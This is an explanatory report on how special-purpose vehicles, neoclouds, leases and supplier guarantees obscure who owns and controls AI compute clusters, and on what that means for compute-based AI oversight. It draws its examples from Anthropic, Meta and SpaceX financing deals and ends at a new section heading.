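# Opaque Compute Financing and Its Consequences for AI Oversight

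## Why AI oversight needs to know who controls a cluster

Opaque compute financing means paying for AI hardware through chains of companies, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell who owns, runs and uses the machines. *Compute* is the computing power used to train or run AI models. An *accelerator* is a specialised chip for that work, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU, and a *cluster* is a group of accelerators networked closely enough that all of them can work on one training run. Companies have long rented compute, but the chain used to be short. A large cloud company owned and operated the chips, and customers paid for time on them. Since 2025, much of the hardware has gone to companies that exist for a single deal, with chip suppliers guaranteeing payments and one firm renting to another. The AI company at the end of the chain may own none of the hardware and have only a contract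 to use it.

Opaque compute financing is awkward for governments because many plans for overseeing advanced AI assume that an official can find a large cluster, learn whose it is and hold that party to a rule.

Such rules rely on two units, FLOP and FLOP/s. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues use FLOP, a count of operations, to measure the calculation in a training run, and treat it as a rough proxy for what the finished model can do. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip or cluster works, and so how large a run it could support. A *compute threshold* is an amount of compute above which a legal duty applies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives two examples, 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ FLOP in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President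 Trump has since revoked. The California report describes such thresholds as a compromise between what lawmakers worry about and what they can measure. They are attractive because they exempt most companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that only a few firms could train frontier models, the most capable of their day, and that each did so once or twice a year.

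### Why compute looks easier to regulate than data or algorithms

Later proposals build on the argument that Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) set out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. An AI developer needs data, algorithms and compute, plus people who know how to combine them. Data and algorithms are information that can be copied easily, whereas accelerators have to be manufactured, shipped, housed and powered. The paper derives four properties of compute from this difference and from the structure of the chip industry.

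Compute is detectable because a frontier training run needs thousands of chips in a building with heavy power and cooling equipment. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws, by the paper's calculation, more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling.

Compute is also excludable. Anyone who wants to run a computation must possess chips or rent them from someone who does, and whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it, most crudely by disconnecting it from the network. Published algorithms can't be controlled this way, and the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

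Compute is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips, and each type has a known speed, memory and bandwidth. The last property is a concentrated supply chain. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPU designs when the paper was written.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties, and data and algorithms no higher than "medium" on any. The ratings are their judgements, but the contrast is hard to dispute.

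They also argue for acting before a model exists, since a trained model is much harder to contain. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, but that a cluster of only a few GPUs can run it afterwards. A regulator can therefore monitor training by watching a small number of very large sites, whereas monitoring every copy of a finished model may require looking almost everywhere.

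The case has well-known weak points, most of which its proponents acknowledge. Some dangerous models may be narrow and need little compute. Developers may learn to spread one training run over many small sites. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of capability, and Barnett cites estimates of that reduction from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, so a fixed threshold could last for years or only for months. A government that accepts lower assurance also has less need to know who holds which chips, because, as Barnett concedes, close monitoring of training matters less to it. Such a government might, for example, rely on legal liability or on companies reporting the results of their own safety frameworks.

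Of the four properties that make compute governable, opaque financing mainly threatens excludability. A building that draws 150 megawatts is just as visible, and its chips just as countable, when a shell company owns the chips as when Microsoft does. But excludability requires a party that possesses the chips and can shut others out, and regulators can base policy on it only if they can name that party. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues could describe the choice as possessing chips or renting them from a cloud provider that did. When five or six companies are involved in one cluster, "possession" needs a more precise definition.

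### Four parties on whom a rule can fall

What the government learns from a rule about compute depends on whether the rule applies to the chip seller, the cluster's owner, the compute provider or the model developer.

Few companies sell AI chips, so they are convenient to supervise. Export controls apply at the point of sale, as would a chip registry, an official record of individual accelerators and their holders, locations and transfers. A seller knows its buyer, but the buyer may not be the company that runs the data centre. According to the notes to *AI Chip Owners*, the research group Epoch AI's running estimate of who holds the world's AI chips, vendors record revenue when they deliver to an immediate customer, which can be a firm that assembles servers for somebody else.

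An owner can report how many chips it has and where they are. Executive Order 14110 aimed at owners by covering companies that "acquire, develop, or possess" a large cluster. A big cloud company that builds for itself does all three, but a financed cluster can split these roles. One company may acquire the chips, another develop the site and a third possess the machines day to day, so under that wording each could think that another is reporting. Sastry and colleagues point out that even when a regulator knows where chips are and who owns them, it learns little about how they are used, since most AI development happens on rented chips.

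A compute provider rents out computing capacity and can observe some of how its customers use it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that providers act as intermediaries for regulators, much as banks do under rules against money laundering. Providers could secure the infrastructure, keep records of usage, verify what customers report and cut off those who break the rules. The starting point would be a know-your-customer (KYC) duty to establish and record who a customer is before serving them. Providers already have most of the data they would need, because they collect billing data and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues judge that a provider can probably tell a large training run from large-scale use of a finished model, and can estimate the number of operations a job consumed. Without access to the customer's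 code and data, it cannot check what data the customer trained on or which safety tests the customer ran.

Heim and colleagues focus their proposal on firms that both own and operate data centres, an assumption that newer financing makes less reliable. They address one loophole by insisting that a technology company should not escape oversight by labelling its own use "internal". In early 2024, they had less reason to consider a provider that operates chips it does not own in a building that belongs to a third company.

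Training thresholds apply to the model developer, who knows the most about a run and has the most to lose by disclosing it. A lab that must report any run above 10²⁶ FLOP must do so even on machines it doesn't own, which is the best argument that ownership is irrelevant. But ownership matters when a regulator wants to check the report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the UK and the US under the 2023 order all relied on compute figures that companies reported about themselves. None had set up an independent technical way to verify that a figure was right, or that a developer had disclosed every run it should have. Without one, the obvious way to check a developer's report is against the records of another party involved in the run, and a regulator can only request those if it knows who the other parties are.

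### An example cluster

A worked example helps to keep the parties apart. Take a cluster of 120,000 accelerators, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

120,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s

No training run reaches peak speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Suppose the cluster runs at 40 per cent of its peak speed, a fraction engineers call utilisation, and trains one model for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds.

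1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s × 0.40 × 7,776,000 s ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is 37 times the EU's threshold and nearly four times the one in the American order. The run would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after about two and a half days and 10²⁶ after about 24, so an official who hears of the cluster a month into the run is too late to ask questions before it crosses either threshold. The hardware also exceeds the 2023 order's threshold for clusters, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives as 10²⁰ operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second.

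Analysts compare clusters of different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. Epoch AI bases the conversion on each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which makes one Google TPUv7 equivalent to about 2.3 H100s. If the accelerators in the example perform like H100s, about 52,000 TPUv7s would match them. If the example cluster used H100s, its computers alone would draw about 153 megawatts, based on the power figure that Sastry and colleagues use.

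A special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company that investors create for one transaction, borrows money, buys the cluster's chips and leases them out. Its lenders take the chips as collateral, which they may seize and sell if the SPV doesn't repay the debt. A property developer owns the building and its power connection. A neocloud, one of the smaller compute providers that specialise in AI, leases the chips from the SPV and the building from the developer, and operates the machines. An AI lab buys the capacity from the neocloud and trains its model there. The lab is the *capacity user*, the company that decides which workloads (computing tasks such as training runs) run on the chips.

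The remaining terms describe features that such a deal may have. An asset or debt is off-balance-sheet for a company that depends on it but does not list it among its own assets and debts, as the SPV's loan would be for the neocloud. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), by staff of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, calls the result "shadow borrowing". In a sale and leaseback, the neocloud would buy the chips itself, sell them to the SPV and rent them back. A backstop is a third party's promise to cover some of the losses if a tenant or borrower stops paying. A residual value guarantee is a promise that an asset will be worth at least a stated amount at a future date. The tenant may give it, but *Appendix A -- Defined terms*, from the Australian Accounting Standards Board (AASB), also allows for a guarantor unrelated to the owner. A step-in right lets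 a lender or guarantor take over a lease or an asset after a default.

A company's beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls it, whatever names appear on its register. Its ultimate parent is the company at the top of its chain of corporate ownership.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal for the AI developer Anthropic that involves nearly the same kinds of parties as the example. An SPV called AI XPV Platform buys Google TPUs with borrowed money and leases them to Anthropic, while the data-centre company Fluidstack rents buildings from the project companies that own them and supplies the space and operating services. The main difference from the example is that Anthropic leases the chips directly from the SPV, so the operator is not a party to the chip lease. Clusters that look the same from outside can therefore differ in who leases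 the chips to whom.

### Six kinds of control

The answer to who controls the example cluster depends on what the person asking wants to do about it. The table lists six kinds of control and who holds each.

| Kind of control | Holder in the example | What an overseer can do after identifying the holder |
|---|---|---|
| Legal title | The SPV | Count the chips, follow or block their sale |
| A lender's claim on the chips | The SPV's lenders | See who may take over after a default, ask for deal records |
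| Physical operation | The neocloud for the machines, the property developer for the building | Inspect, have the operator cut off a customer |
| Contractual right to capacity | The neocloud under its lease, the AI lab under its purchase contract | Add up the capacity available to one user |
| Decision to start or stop a workload | The AI lab | Order a halt, penalise an unlawful run |
| Influence through shares | Investors in the SPV, the neocloud and the lab | Group related companies, pursue a parent |

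Legal title, which is what people usually mean by ownership, is a poor guide to who uses the chips. The IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 16 Leases*, the lease accounting rule in many countries outside the United States, defines a lease as a contract that conveys the right to control how an identified asset is used, for a period and in return for payment. When the SPV signs a lease, it keeps title to the chips but gives up control of their use. If an official ordered it to stop a training run, it may have no staff in the building and no login to the machines. A fine would not do much better. The SPV has little besides the chips, the lease and the debt, so its investors and lenders would bear the cost while the run continued. Knowing who holds title still helps officials count chips and allows them to intervene before the chips go to a new holder.

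A lender has no say over daily operations while the payments arrive, but its claim can extend well beyond the chips. The World Bank's guide to infrastructure finance, *Lender Protections and Government Support in PPPs*, discusses whether lenders can take security over a project's shares, bank accounts and contract rights as well as its physical assets. It also describes step-in rights, which let lenders take control of a project when the company running it fails to perform. A default can therefore quickly change who is entitled to 120,000 accelerators, without any new purchase for a seller to report. In the Anthropic deal, the party to watch is Broadcom, which guarantees most of the debt. Epoch AI reports that if Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the chip lease or arrange for the equipment to be sold. An overseer who knows of such rights in advance can ask for notice before anyone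 uses them. Lenders also keep good records. In the same deal, they release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, which creates a dated record of deliveries.

An inspector would go to the neocloud, which physically operates the cluster. It has the machines and the usage logs, and it can lock a customer out, which Heim and colleagues call highly feasible because providers do it routinely. However, they judged in 2024 that providers could not identify and stop a single model among a customer's workloads without seeing the customer's code or data. An emergency order to the neocloud might therefore stop everything the lab runs there, including services that the public depends on. The property developer has a cruder form of control. It holds the keys to the building and controls the electricity supply, but knows almost nothing about what the chips are computing.

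Rights to computing capacity cover future use as well as present use. Large users commit to leases or to what a Bank for International Settlements publication calls capacity offtake agreements, which are long-term commitments to buy or reserve power and compute. They can sign these contracts long before the data centre is built. At Lake Mariner, a data-centre site in the Anthropic deal, Fluidstack's initial lease on each building runs for ten years from delivery, with options for ten more. An overseer who can read these contracts can estimate the scale at which each lab will be able to train in two years, and can add up what one lab has rented from several providers. The contracts do not show what the lab will do with the capacity, or whether it will use it at all.

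Safety rules are mostly about control over starting and stopping a workload. In the example, that control belongs to one party, the lab, but the lab may have thousands of employees. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the effective capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and intervene while intervention can still change the outcome, with accountability for failing to do so. It distinguishes technical control, whether anyone can stop a system, from institutional control, whether someone has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. The neocloud in the example has technical control over the run but hardly any institutional control, because it cannot see the lab's safety tests and loses revenue if it shuts the run down. The paper is about institutions and did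 not study clusters, but its criticism that different parties hold the abilities to build, check and stop, with no structure connecting them, applies well here. An overseer would want the name of the person at the lab who can halt a run, and of someone at the neocloud who can do so if that person does not answer.

Shareholders can influence the people who run a company, and how much influence they have depends on the size of their stake and the rights attached to it. A large technology company may hold a minority stake in the SPV whose chips it rents, which is typical of the biggest firms' off-balance-sheet deals, according to a Bank for International Settlements paper. At Lake Mariner, Google received rights to acquire shares in TeraWulf, the site's developer, in return for its guarantee. Neither arrangement shows that the shareholder can tell an operator to stop a run. Shareholdings do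 let an overseer see that apparently separate companies belong to one group. The overseer can then treat their clusters together and, where the law allows, penalize a parent that has the money to pay.

Whether a rule applies can depend on which of these kinds of control it counts. Suppose that two SPVs had bought the example cluster, 60,000 chips each, because two sets of lenders wanted separate collateral. Each SPV would own 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. A rule with a threshold of 10²⁰ FLOP/s that counted chips by legal owner would cover neither SPV, even though the neocloud would still operate one cluster of 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s and the lab would still train one model on it. Epoch AI faces the same question when it estimates chip ownership. It attributes ownership without strict legal criteria and credits rented compute to the cloud company that supplies it. That is reasonable for a research group that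 publishes its conventions, but a regulator has to write its convention into law, and companies could then take the rule into account when deciding how many SPVs to set up.

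## Tracing chips owned by a special purpose vehicle

When an SPV owns a cluster, an official has to find the vehicle itself, its shareholders, its lenders, the lease, the guarantor and the terms that take effect after a default. Usually no single company publishes all six. Each party discloses its own part under its own rules, so the official spends most of the time searching one company's documents for facts about another. Anthropic's 2026 financing of Google TPUs is a good first example because outsiders have already pieced most of it together.

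### The vehicle, its shareholders and its lenders

The search begins with the vehicle's registered company name. In the United States, a lender that takes equipment as collateral normally files a public notice in the state where the borrower is registered. Anyone can search these lien filings, but only by the borrower's legal name, and announcements tend to use a brand. Epoch AI calls the vehicle "AI XPV Platform" in its text and "AI Hardware XPV" in a chart. The law firm Latham & Watkins advised Apollo, the investment company leading the deal, and the firm's *Latham Represents Apollo in US$35 Billion Capital Solution* (2026) uses "AI XPV Platform" to mean Broadcom's whole programme for supplying AI labs with more than 20 gigawatts of compute through 2028. More vehicles may well follow under the same brand, so an official should ask for the registered name first.

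Quartz (2026) reports that Atlas SP Partners, a unit of Apollo, set up the vehicle, which bought the chips with a mixture of debt and equity. *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, a newsletter article by Cape Fear Advisors, gives the fullest reconstruction from company filings, though it predates any public filing by Anthropic. It cites press reports that put the equity near $800 million and describes Apollo as the holder of this stake, which takes the first losses if the deal goes wrong. The vehicle also has $34.5 billion of debt, so the equity is about 2 per cent of the funding. An official who traces ownership through the share register therefore reaches a fund manager that supplied little of the money and doesn't train AI models.

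The debt comes in three tranches, which are groups of lenders with different claims on the same assets.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The vehicle repays A1 and A2 before B, so B lenders charge more. Epoch AI treats the 2.75-point difference between A2 and B as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's support, because the difference also reflects A2's priority in repayment.

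According to Quartz, other investors took about half of the total debt from the lead lenders. A complete list of lenders would be long, and it would soon be out of date because notes like these can change hands. It would also be of little use, because after a default noteholders normally act through a trustee or agent who holds the collateral on their behalf. An official should record the name of that trustee or agent.

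The $34.5 billion is a poor measure of the hardware in place, because lenders release the money as racks (cabinets of servers) arrive. Epoch AI expects them to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. An official who converted the full $34.5 billion into a chip count when Apollo and its partners announced the deal in June 2026 would have included many chips that had not yet been delivered.

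### The lease, the guarantor and a default

Anthropic has committed to lease the TPU systems from the vehicle for five years, and its rent repays the debt. The systems need more than a gigawatt of power, at least six times what the computers in the example cluster would draw. In this deal, the company leasing the systems is also the one using them, and the parties made its name public. In Apollo's announcement (2026), Broadcom described Anthropic as the platform's first customer.

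Broadcom was less forthcoming in its filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Cape Fear Advisors found that in April Broadcom named Google and Anthropic when it described the computing capacity, but referred only to "certain operational and financial partners" when it described the financing. Its June quarterly report included a note on the financing that called Anthropic "a customer" and Apollo "an investor partner". The rules would have allowed Broadcom to use the names. It may have signed a confidentiality agreement, or it may have followed common practice, since the neocloud CoreWeave calls its largest customer "Customer A". An official who searched the June report for "Anthropic" would have missed the most useful document in the case.

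The same note puts Broadcom's maximum exposure, which reporters had described as undisclosed, at $29 billion. US accounting rules require a guarantor to disclose the most it could have to pay, before subtracting anything it might recover. The figure is $1 billion less than the $30 billion of debt Broadcom supports, but the gap probably matters little. Broadcom's exposure grows as racks arrive and shrinks as Anthropic pays, so the full $30 billion may never be outstanding at once.

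As a rough example of a default, suppose Anthropic stops paying after the vehicle has drawn all $34.5 billion and repaid none of it, and the racks then sell for $12 billion.

Senior debt still unpaid after the sale: $30 billion − $12 billion = $18 billion, which Broadcom covers

Junior debt recovered from the sale: $0 of $4.5 billion

The junior lenders could pursue other claims under the contracts, but the racks would have been sold. The buyer matters more for AI oversight than the losses do, because it would now own a gigawatt of accelerators. Broadcom could instead take over the lease, as the previous section described. The vehicle would keep title and the lenders would keep their collateral, so a registry of chip owners would show no change, even though Broadcom would now have the right to use every chip. Of the six items, the default terms are the easiest to skip, but they are the only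 ones from which an official can learn who may control the cluster next.

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists 33 exhibits from the filing, including a chip lease, a list of subsidiaries and an agreement under which Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of cash rent. An Anthropic subsidiary owes that rent to Broadcom under an equipment lease. The landlord in the Apollo deal is the SPV, so an official should not assume that the two leases cover the same chips. The subsidiary's name, the equipment schedules and any transfer of the lease from one landlord to another would show whether they do.

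Anthropic blacked out large parts of these contracts, including the price of each group of chips and the units of capacity on which Amazon's money depends. SEC rules let a company withhold terms it treats as confidential if they are not material to investors. SEC staff can ask for the full text, but that right does not automatically extend to a government office responsible for AI safety.

On the day of Anthropic's filing, four banks and investment firms announced a second, larger vehicle. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes an SPV that will buy Broadcom accelerators and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. Three of the four firms are arranging the senior debt, and Blackstone is providing the committed part of the junior debt. Broadcom supports the value of the chips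 up to the amount of the senior debt. The release identifies the user, the main lenders and the guarantor, but does not name the vehicle or its shareholders. In September, The Next Web's *Broadcom seeks more than $60bn in debt to fund AI chips* had reported that Broadcom was still looking for the money. The financing was committed by late October.

### Five buildings and one tenant

The data centres that house the chips have their own special purpose vehicles. According to Capacity's *Inside the $35bn deal* (2026), the first gigawatt of the TPU deal is going to sites that Fluidstack operates. Epoch AI identifies five data centre projects, each with its own project company that borrows money, builds the data centre and leases the finished space to Fluidstack for Anthropic's use.

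| Project | Sponsor | Power for computing equipment | Project debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.200 billion |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.733 billion |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.300 billion |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.250 billion |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 MW | $5.700 billion |
| Total | | 1,428 MW | $15.183 billion |

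An official who sorted these sites by owner would see five medium-sized projects with little in common. Sorting them by tenant would show that all five, totaling 1.43 gigawatts, are reserved for one AI lab. The debt figures don't show this or even rank the sites by size. River Bend borrowed slightly more than Lake Mariner for about two-thirds of the power, so the size of a loan is not a reliable basis for estimating computing capacity.

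At Lake Mariner, for example, investors lent $3.2 billion at 7.75 per cent to project companies that TeraWulf sponsors, before the buildings existed. TeraWulf has promised to fund the buildings' completion. Fluidstack starts paying rent as each building is delivered, and Google's support begins with each lease. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or fund a termination payment that goes towards the debt.

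Google's rights therefore depend on Fluidstack defaulting, and Broadcom's rights depend on Anthropic defaulting. If Anthropic ran out of money, it might miss its payments to both the chip vehicle and Fluidstack, and Fluidstack might then miss its own rent. Broadcom could end up with the lease on the racks while Google held the lease on the building around them, and neither could run the cluster without the other's agreement. An overseer who had read only the chip documents would miss this risk, so the six-item search has to cover the building as well as the hardware.

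Cape Fear Advisors reports that TeraWulf later disclosed a twenty-year, roughly $19 billion lease to Anthropic in Hawesville, Kentucky. TeraWulf said an "investment-grade credit" was expected to support the payments, but did not name the guarantor. This is the reverse of Broadcom's earlier disclosure, which identified Broadcom as guarantor but omitted the tenant.

Some arrangements are still mostly plans. In August 2026, Macquarie (2026) announced Theseus Infrastructure, a platform that its funds will own with GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, to develop and operate data centres and lease them to Anthropic. The partners had not yet identified new sites. An official should record such a platform but add no capacity to Anthropic's total until there is a site and a signed lease.

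### Meta, SpaceX and Amazon

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana involves the same kinds of parties, but the vehicle owns the campus rather than the chips. Meta announced in October 2025 that funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, would own 80 per cent of a joint venture to develop the campus and Meta would keep 20 per cent. The venture's budget of about $27 billion pays for buildings and for long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. Meta manages the construction and rents the campus under leases that initially last only four years but can be extended by Meta. In return for the freedom to leave, Meta gave the venture a capped residual value guarantee covering the first 16 years of operation. A search for Hyperion's owner therefore leads mainly to Blue Owl, although Meta is the builder, tenant and guarantor.

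SpaceX's lease, by contrast, covers the chips but not the buildings. In October, Reuters' *SpaceX enters $40 billion deal with Apollo for AI chip financing* (2026) reported that SpaceX had a commitment letter but no final lease. SpaceX signed the lease on 1 December. *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) reports that a lessor managed by an Apollo affiliate will buy up to $51.3 billion of equipment, and that SpaceX will pay 15 per cent of the price of each batch before the lessor buys it.

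15% × $51.3 billion ≈ $7.7 billion paid in advance

85% × $51.3 billion ≈ $43.6 billion financed by the lessor

The $51.3 billion is a ceiling, while the October estimate of about $40 billion covered only principal payments, so the two figures are not directly comparable. SpaceX's filing gives the interest rate, about 8.28 per cent, but does not identify the data halls that will hold the chips, so an official could not tell from it which building to inspect. The lease schedules should help trace the chips, since Reuters reports that each lease runs from the day its equipment arrives.

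The press has also reported a sale and leaseback by Amazon worth about $8 billion. Such deals complicate a registry because title passes to an investor while the machines stay in place, with the same operator and often the same customers. Until an Amazon filing confirms that the deal was completed, an overseer should log it as reported but unconfirmed and leave Amazon's recorded holdings unchanged.

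### Whose balance sheet shows the chips

Company accounts seem to offer a quick way to identify who controls an SPV, because accountants also have to decide this. Two tests are relevant.

The first concerns the vehicle as a whole. Under US rules, a company must consolidate an SPV of this kind, adding the vehicle's assets and debts to its own, if it directs the activities that most affect the vehicle's economic performance and also either bears the vehicle's losses or has a right to its gains. Cape Fear Advisors explains that a company with some other interest in the vehicle discloses that interest without consolidating.

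This test differs from AI oversight in its focus on economic performance. A chip-leasing vehicle earns money by buying equipment, collecting rent, and reselling or re-leasing the machines when the lease ends. Its performance might depend mostly on who manages a default or sells the used chips. The tenant can choose every workload the chips run without directing those activities. For example, Meta keeps the Hyperion joint venture off its balance sheet, on the view that it does not direct the activities that matter most to the venture's performance, although Meta oversees construction and occupies the campus.

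The second test, which concerns the asset, comes closer to what a regulator wants to know. A lease gives the customer control over the use of an identified asset, including the right to substantially all the economic benefit from using it. The customer then records a right-of-use asset and a matching debt, valued at what the future rent is worth today. Anthropic's direct lease of TPUs from the SPV would normally count as a lease. In the example cluster, however, the lab buys its capacity from the neocloud. If the neocloud can freely move the lab's work between machines for its own benefit, there is no identified asset and so no lease, and the lab's accounts show a purchase commitment. If the lab has a dedicated cluster and decides what runs on it, the contract may be a lease even if both sides call it a cloud service.

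SpaceX illustrates how a named lessee may not be the only user. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes an agreement in SpaceX's prospectus under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two SpaceX clusters. A company that rents chips from an SPV can rent out the capacity to others, and the lease test does not show how many more times that capacity is rented out.

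Even when the test identifies the right company, it produces a sum of money that changes for reasons unrelated to computing. Suppose a lab pays $100 million a quarter for five years and its accountants use an interest rate of 2 per cent a quarter.

Lease debt at the start: $100 million × (1 − 1.02⁻²⁰) ÷ 0.02 ≈ $1,635 million

Lease debt after ten quarters: $100 million × (1 − 1.02⁻¹⁰) ÷ 0.02 ≈ $898 million

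The debt has fallen by 45 per cent, and the lab still has every chip it started with.

Timing causes a larger error. A lease reaches the balance sheet only when the landlord makes the asset available. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while its leases signed but not yet started grew from about $50.2 billion to about $321.4 billion. The filing discloses those leases, but the balance sheet omits them. Anyone who looked only at what Anthropic owned would have greatly underestimated one of the world's largest users of compute. The commitments give advance warning of capacity due to begin between 2026 and 2028, but they mix chips with buildings and overlap with other totals in the filing, so nobody can convert them directly into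 FLOP/s.

Accounting rules also require less detail from larger companies about a holding of a given size, because disclosure depends on whether a fact is material, meaning that it would matter to that company's investors. Cape Fear Advisors compares two shareholders in Anthropic. Google held roughly 14 per cent and could include the stake in a general line of its accounts, whereas Destiny Tech100, a small investment fund, had to name Anthropic because its $100 million stake was a large part of the fund. A rule that relied on materiality to reveal large clusters would therefore work worst for the largest companies, which are the most likely to have them.

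### The SEC staff letter on data centre bonds

Some data centre owners raise money through securitisation, which means selling bonds that investors expect to be repaid from a particular set of assets. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required the sponsors of many such deals to keep part of the risk. On 23 July 2026 Latham & Watkins asked SEC staff whether data centre securitisations fell under the relevant definition of an asset-backed security. The staff agreed on 29 July that they did not.

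*Data centre securitisation* (Stan, 2026) explains that the argument depends on whether the asset is "self-liquidating", meaning that it turns into cash within a finite period. A mortgage is self-liquidating because the borrower's repayments extinguish it. A data centre outlasts the bonds and may gain value, and the issuer still owns the building after repaying investors.

According to the law firm Dechert, the exemption covers a particular structure in which the company that issues the bonds owns the data centre itself and pays investors from the centre's net operating income. Alston & Bird's *SEC Releases Guidance on Data Center Securitizations* (2026) cautions that bonds backed by a mortgage on a single property still need separate analysis.

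The SEC staff letter has limited legal weight. Akin's *SEC Staff Guidance Clarifies the Exchange Act ABS Analysis* calls it a staff view, not a Commission action, and Stan notes that the letter disclaims any legal force. Issuers will still rely on it for deals that closely match the one Latham & Watkins described, because the staff who wrote it would normally be the first to object. But a court or a future Commission could take another view.

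The reasoning also does not apply easily to a vehicle that owns only chips, so that vehicle's lawyers would need a separate argument. Stan lists buildings, power, cooling and land among the collateral, and these can plausibly outlast a bond. Accelerators on a five-year lease lose value quickly, and much of what the lenders are buying is the rent, which looks more like the loans and leases the definition was written for.

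Exempting data-center bonds from securitization rules does little harm to AI oversight. Trapanick and Carpenter, in *SEC Exempts Data-Center Bonds From Key Securitization Rules*, report that a major subset of these bonds no longer needs the disclosures and investor protections that apply to similar deals. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Letter Delivers Regulatory Clarity for Data Center Securitizations* (2026) adds that issuers had followed some of the rules voluntarily since 2018 because they were unsure whether they had to. Some records may therefore become less detailed, but the rules exist to protect investors and never required an issuer to report how many accelerators a tenant had installed or which models it trained on them.

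### What stays hidden, and from whom

Epoch AI argues that these vehicles, which critics call opaque, let lenders see exactly what they are lending against, because the lease, the racks and the debt are all in one company. It says the structure also lets Broadcom specify when its support begins and how much it can owe. This is convincing for the parties to the deal, and lenders also set their rates according to what they see. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports rates on CoreWeave's equipment loans ranging from 7 per cent for a facility secured on equipment that serves Meta to 15 per cent for an early loan that CoreWeave guaranteed itself. The age of the loans explains some of the spread, but lenders could hardly have given Meta's contract such a good rate without knowing that Meta was the customer.

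Investors do lack one important fact, the price of used accelerators several years from now. Cape Fear Advisors points out that none of the filings around the Anthropic vehicle includes it. Nobody can measure this risk yet, and listing the chips on Anthropic's own balance sheet would not change that.

The public sees much less than the lenders do. Apollo described the June deal as the largest private financing ever, and the offering documents for a private deal go to prospective investors rather than a public archive. Credit ratings may be private too. Lien filings are public, but they often describe the collateral in a few broad words. Outsiders learned much of what they know from Broadcom, a listed company whose guarantee was large enough to require disclosure. If the guarantor, the lenders and the user had all been private companies, the public record of the same vehicle might have contained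 little more than a lien notice. Even a listed company may not mention a contract in its filings. Cape Fear Advisors found a CoreWeave contract with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, in a press release but in none of CoreWeave's SEC filings.

The best argument against banning such vehicles is that they leave more records than a cash purchase would. If Anthropic had bought the TPUs with its own cash while private, it would have owned them outright and had no duty to tell the public. Broadcom's accounts would have shown no guarantee, no lender would have had a claim to register, and no outside party would have checked deliveries before releasing money. Borrowing creates records because outside lenders want proof, and the Broadcom guarantee, like those Nvidia gives elsewhere, adds another company that has to keep them.

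Much of the information an AI regulator needs already exists in private files. The delivery records of AI XPV Platform's lenders could show the type and number of the chips, and probably the site, in far more detail than any public filing. But the regulator has no right to see these records unless a law provides one, and the lenders have no reason to volunteer them. Even with full access to the financing documents, the regulator would have to ask Anthropic or Fluidstack what the chips are being used for, because lenders care whether the rent is paid and whether the racks keep their value, and a training run that crosses a legal threshold affects neither.

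## Tracing suppliers' guarantees and shareholdings

Broadcom's guarantee for Anthropic's chips is part of a wider practice in which chip suppliers use their own money or credit to help customers buy from them. A supplier may buy shares in a customer, give the customer shares of its own, guarantee a lease, or promise to rent capacity that the customer can't sell. Some of these deals give the supplier a right to use the capacity or take it over. All of them give the supplier a financial interest in companies that officials may want to ask it about.

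### How suppliers fund their own customers

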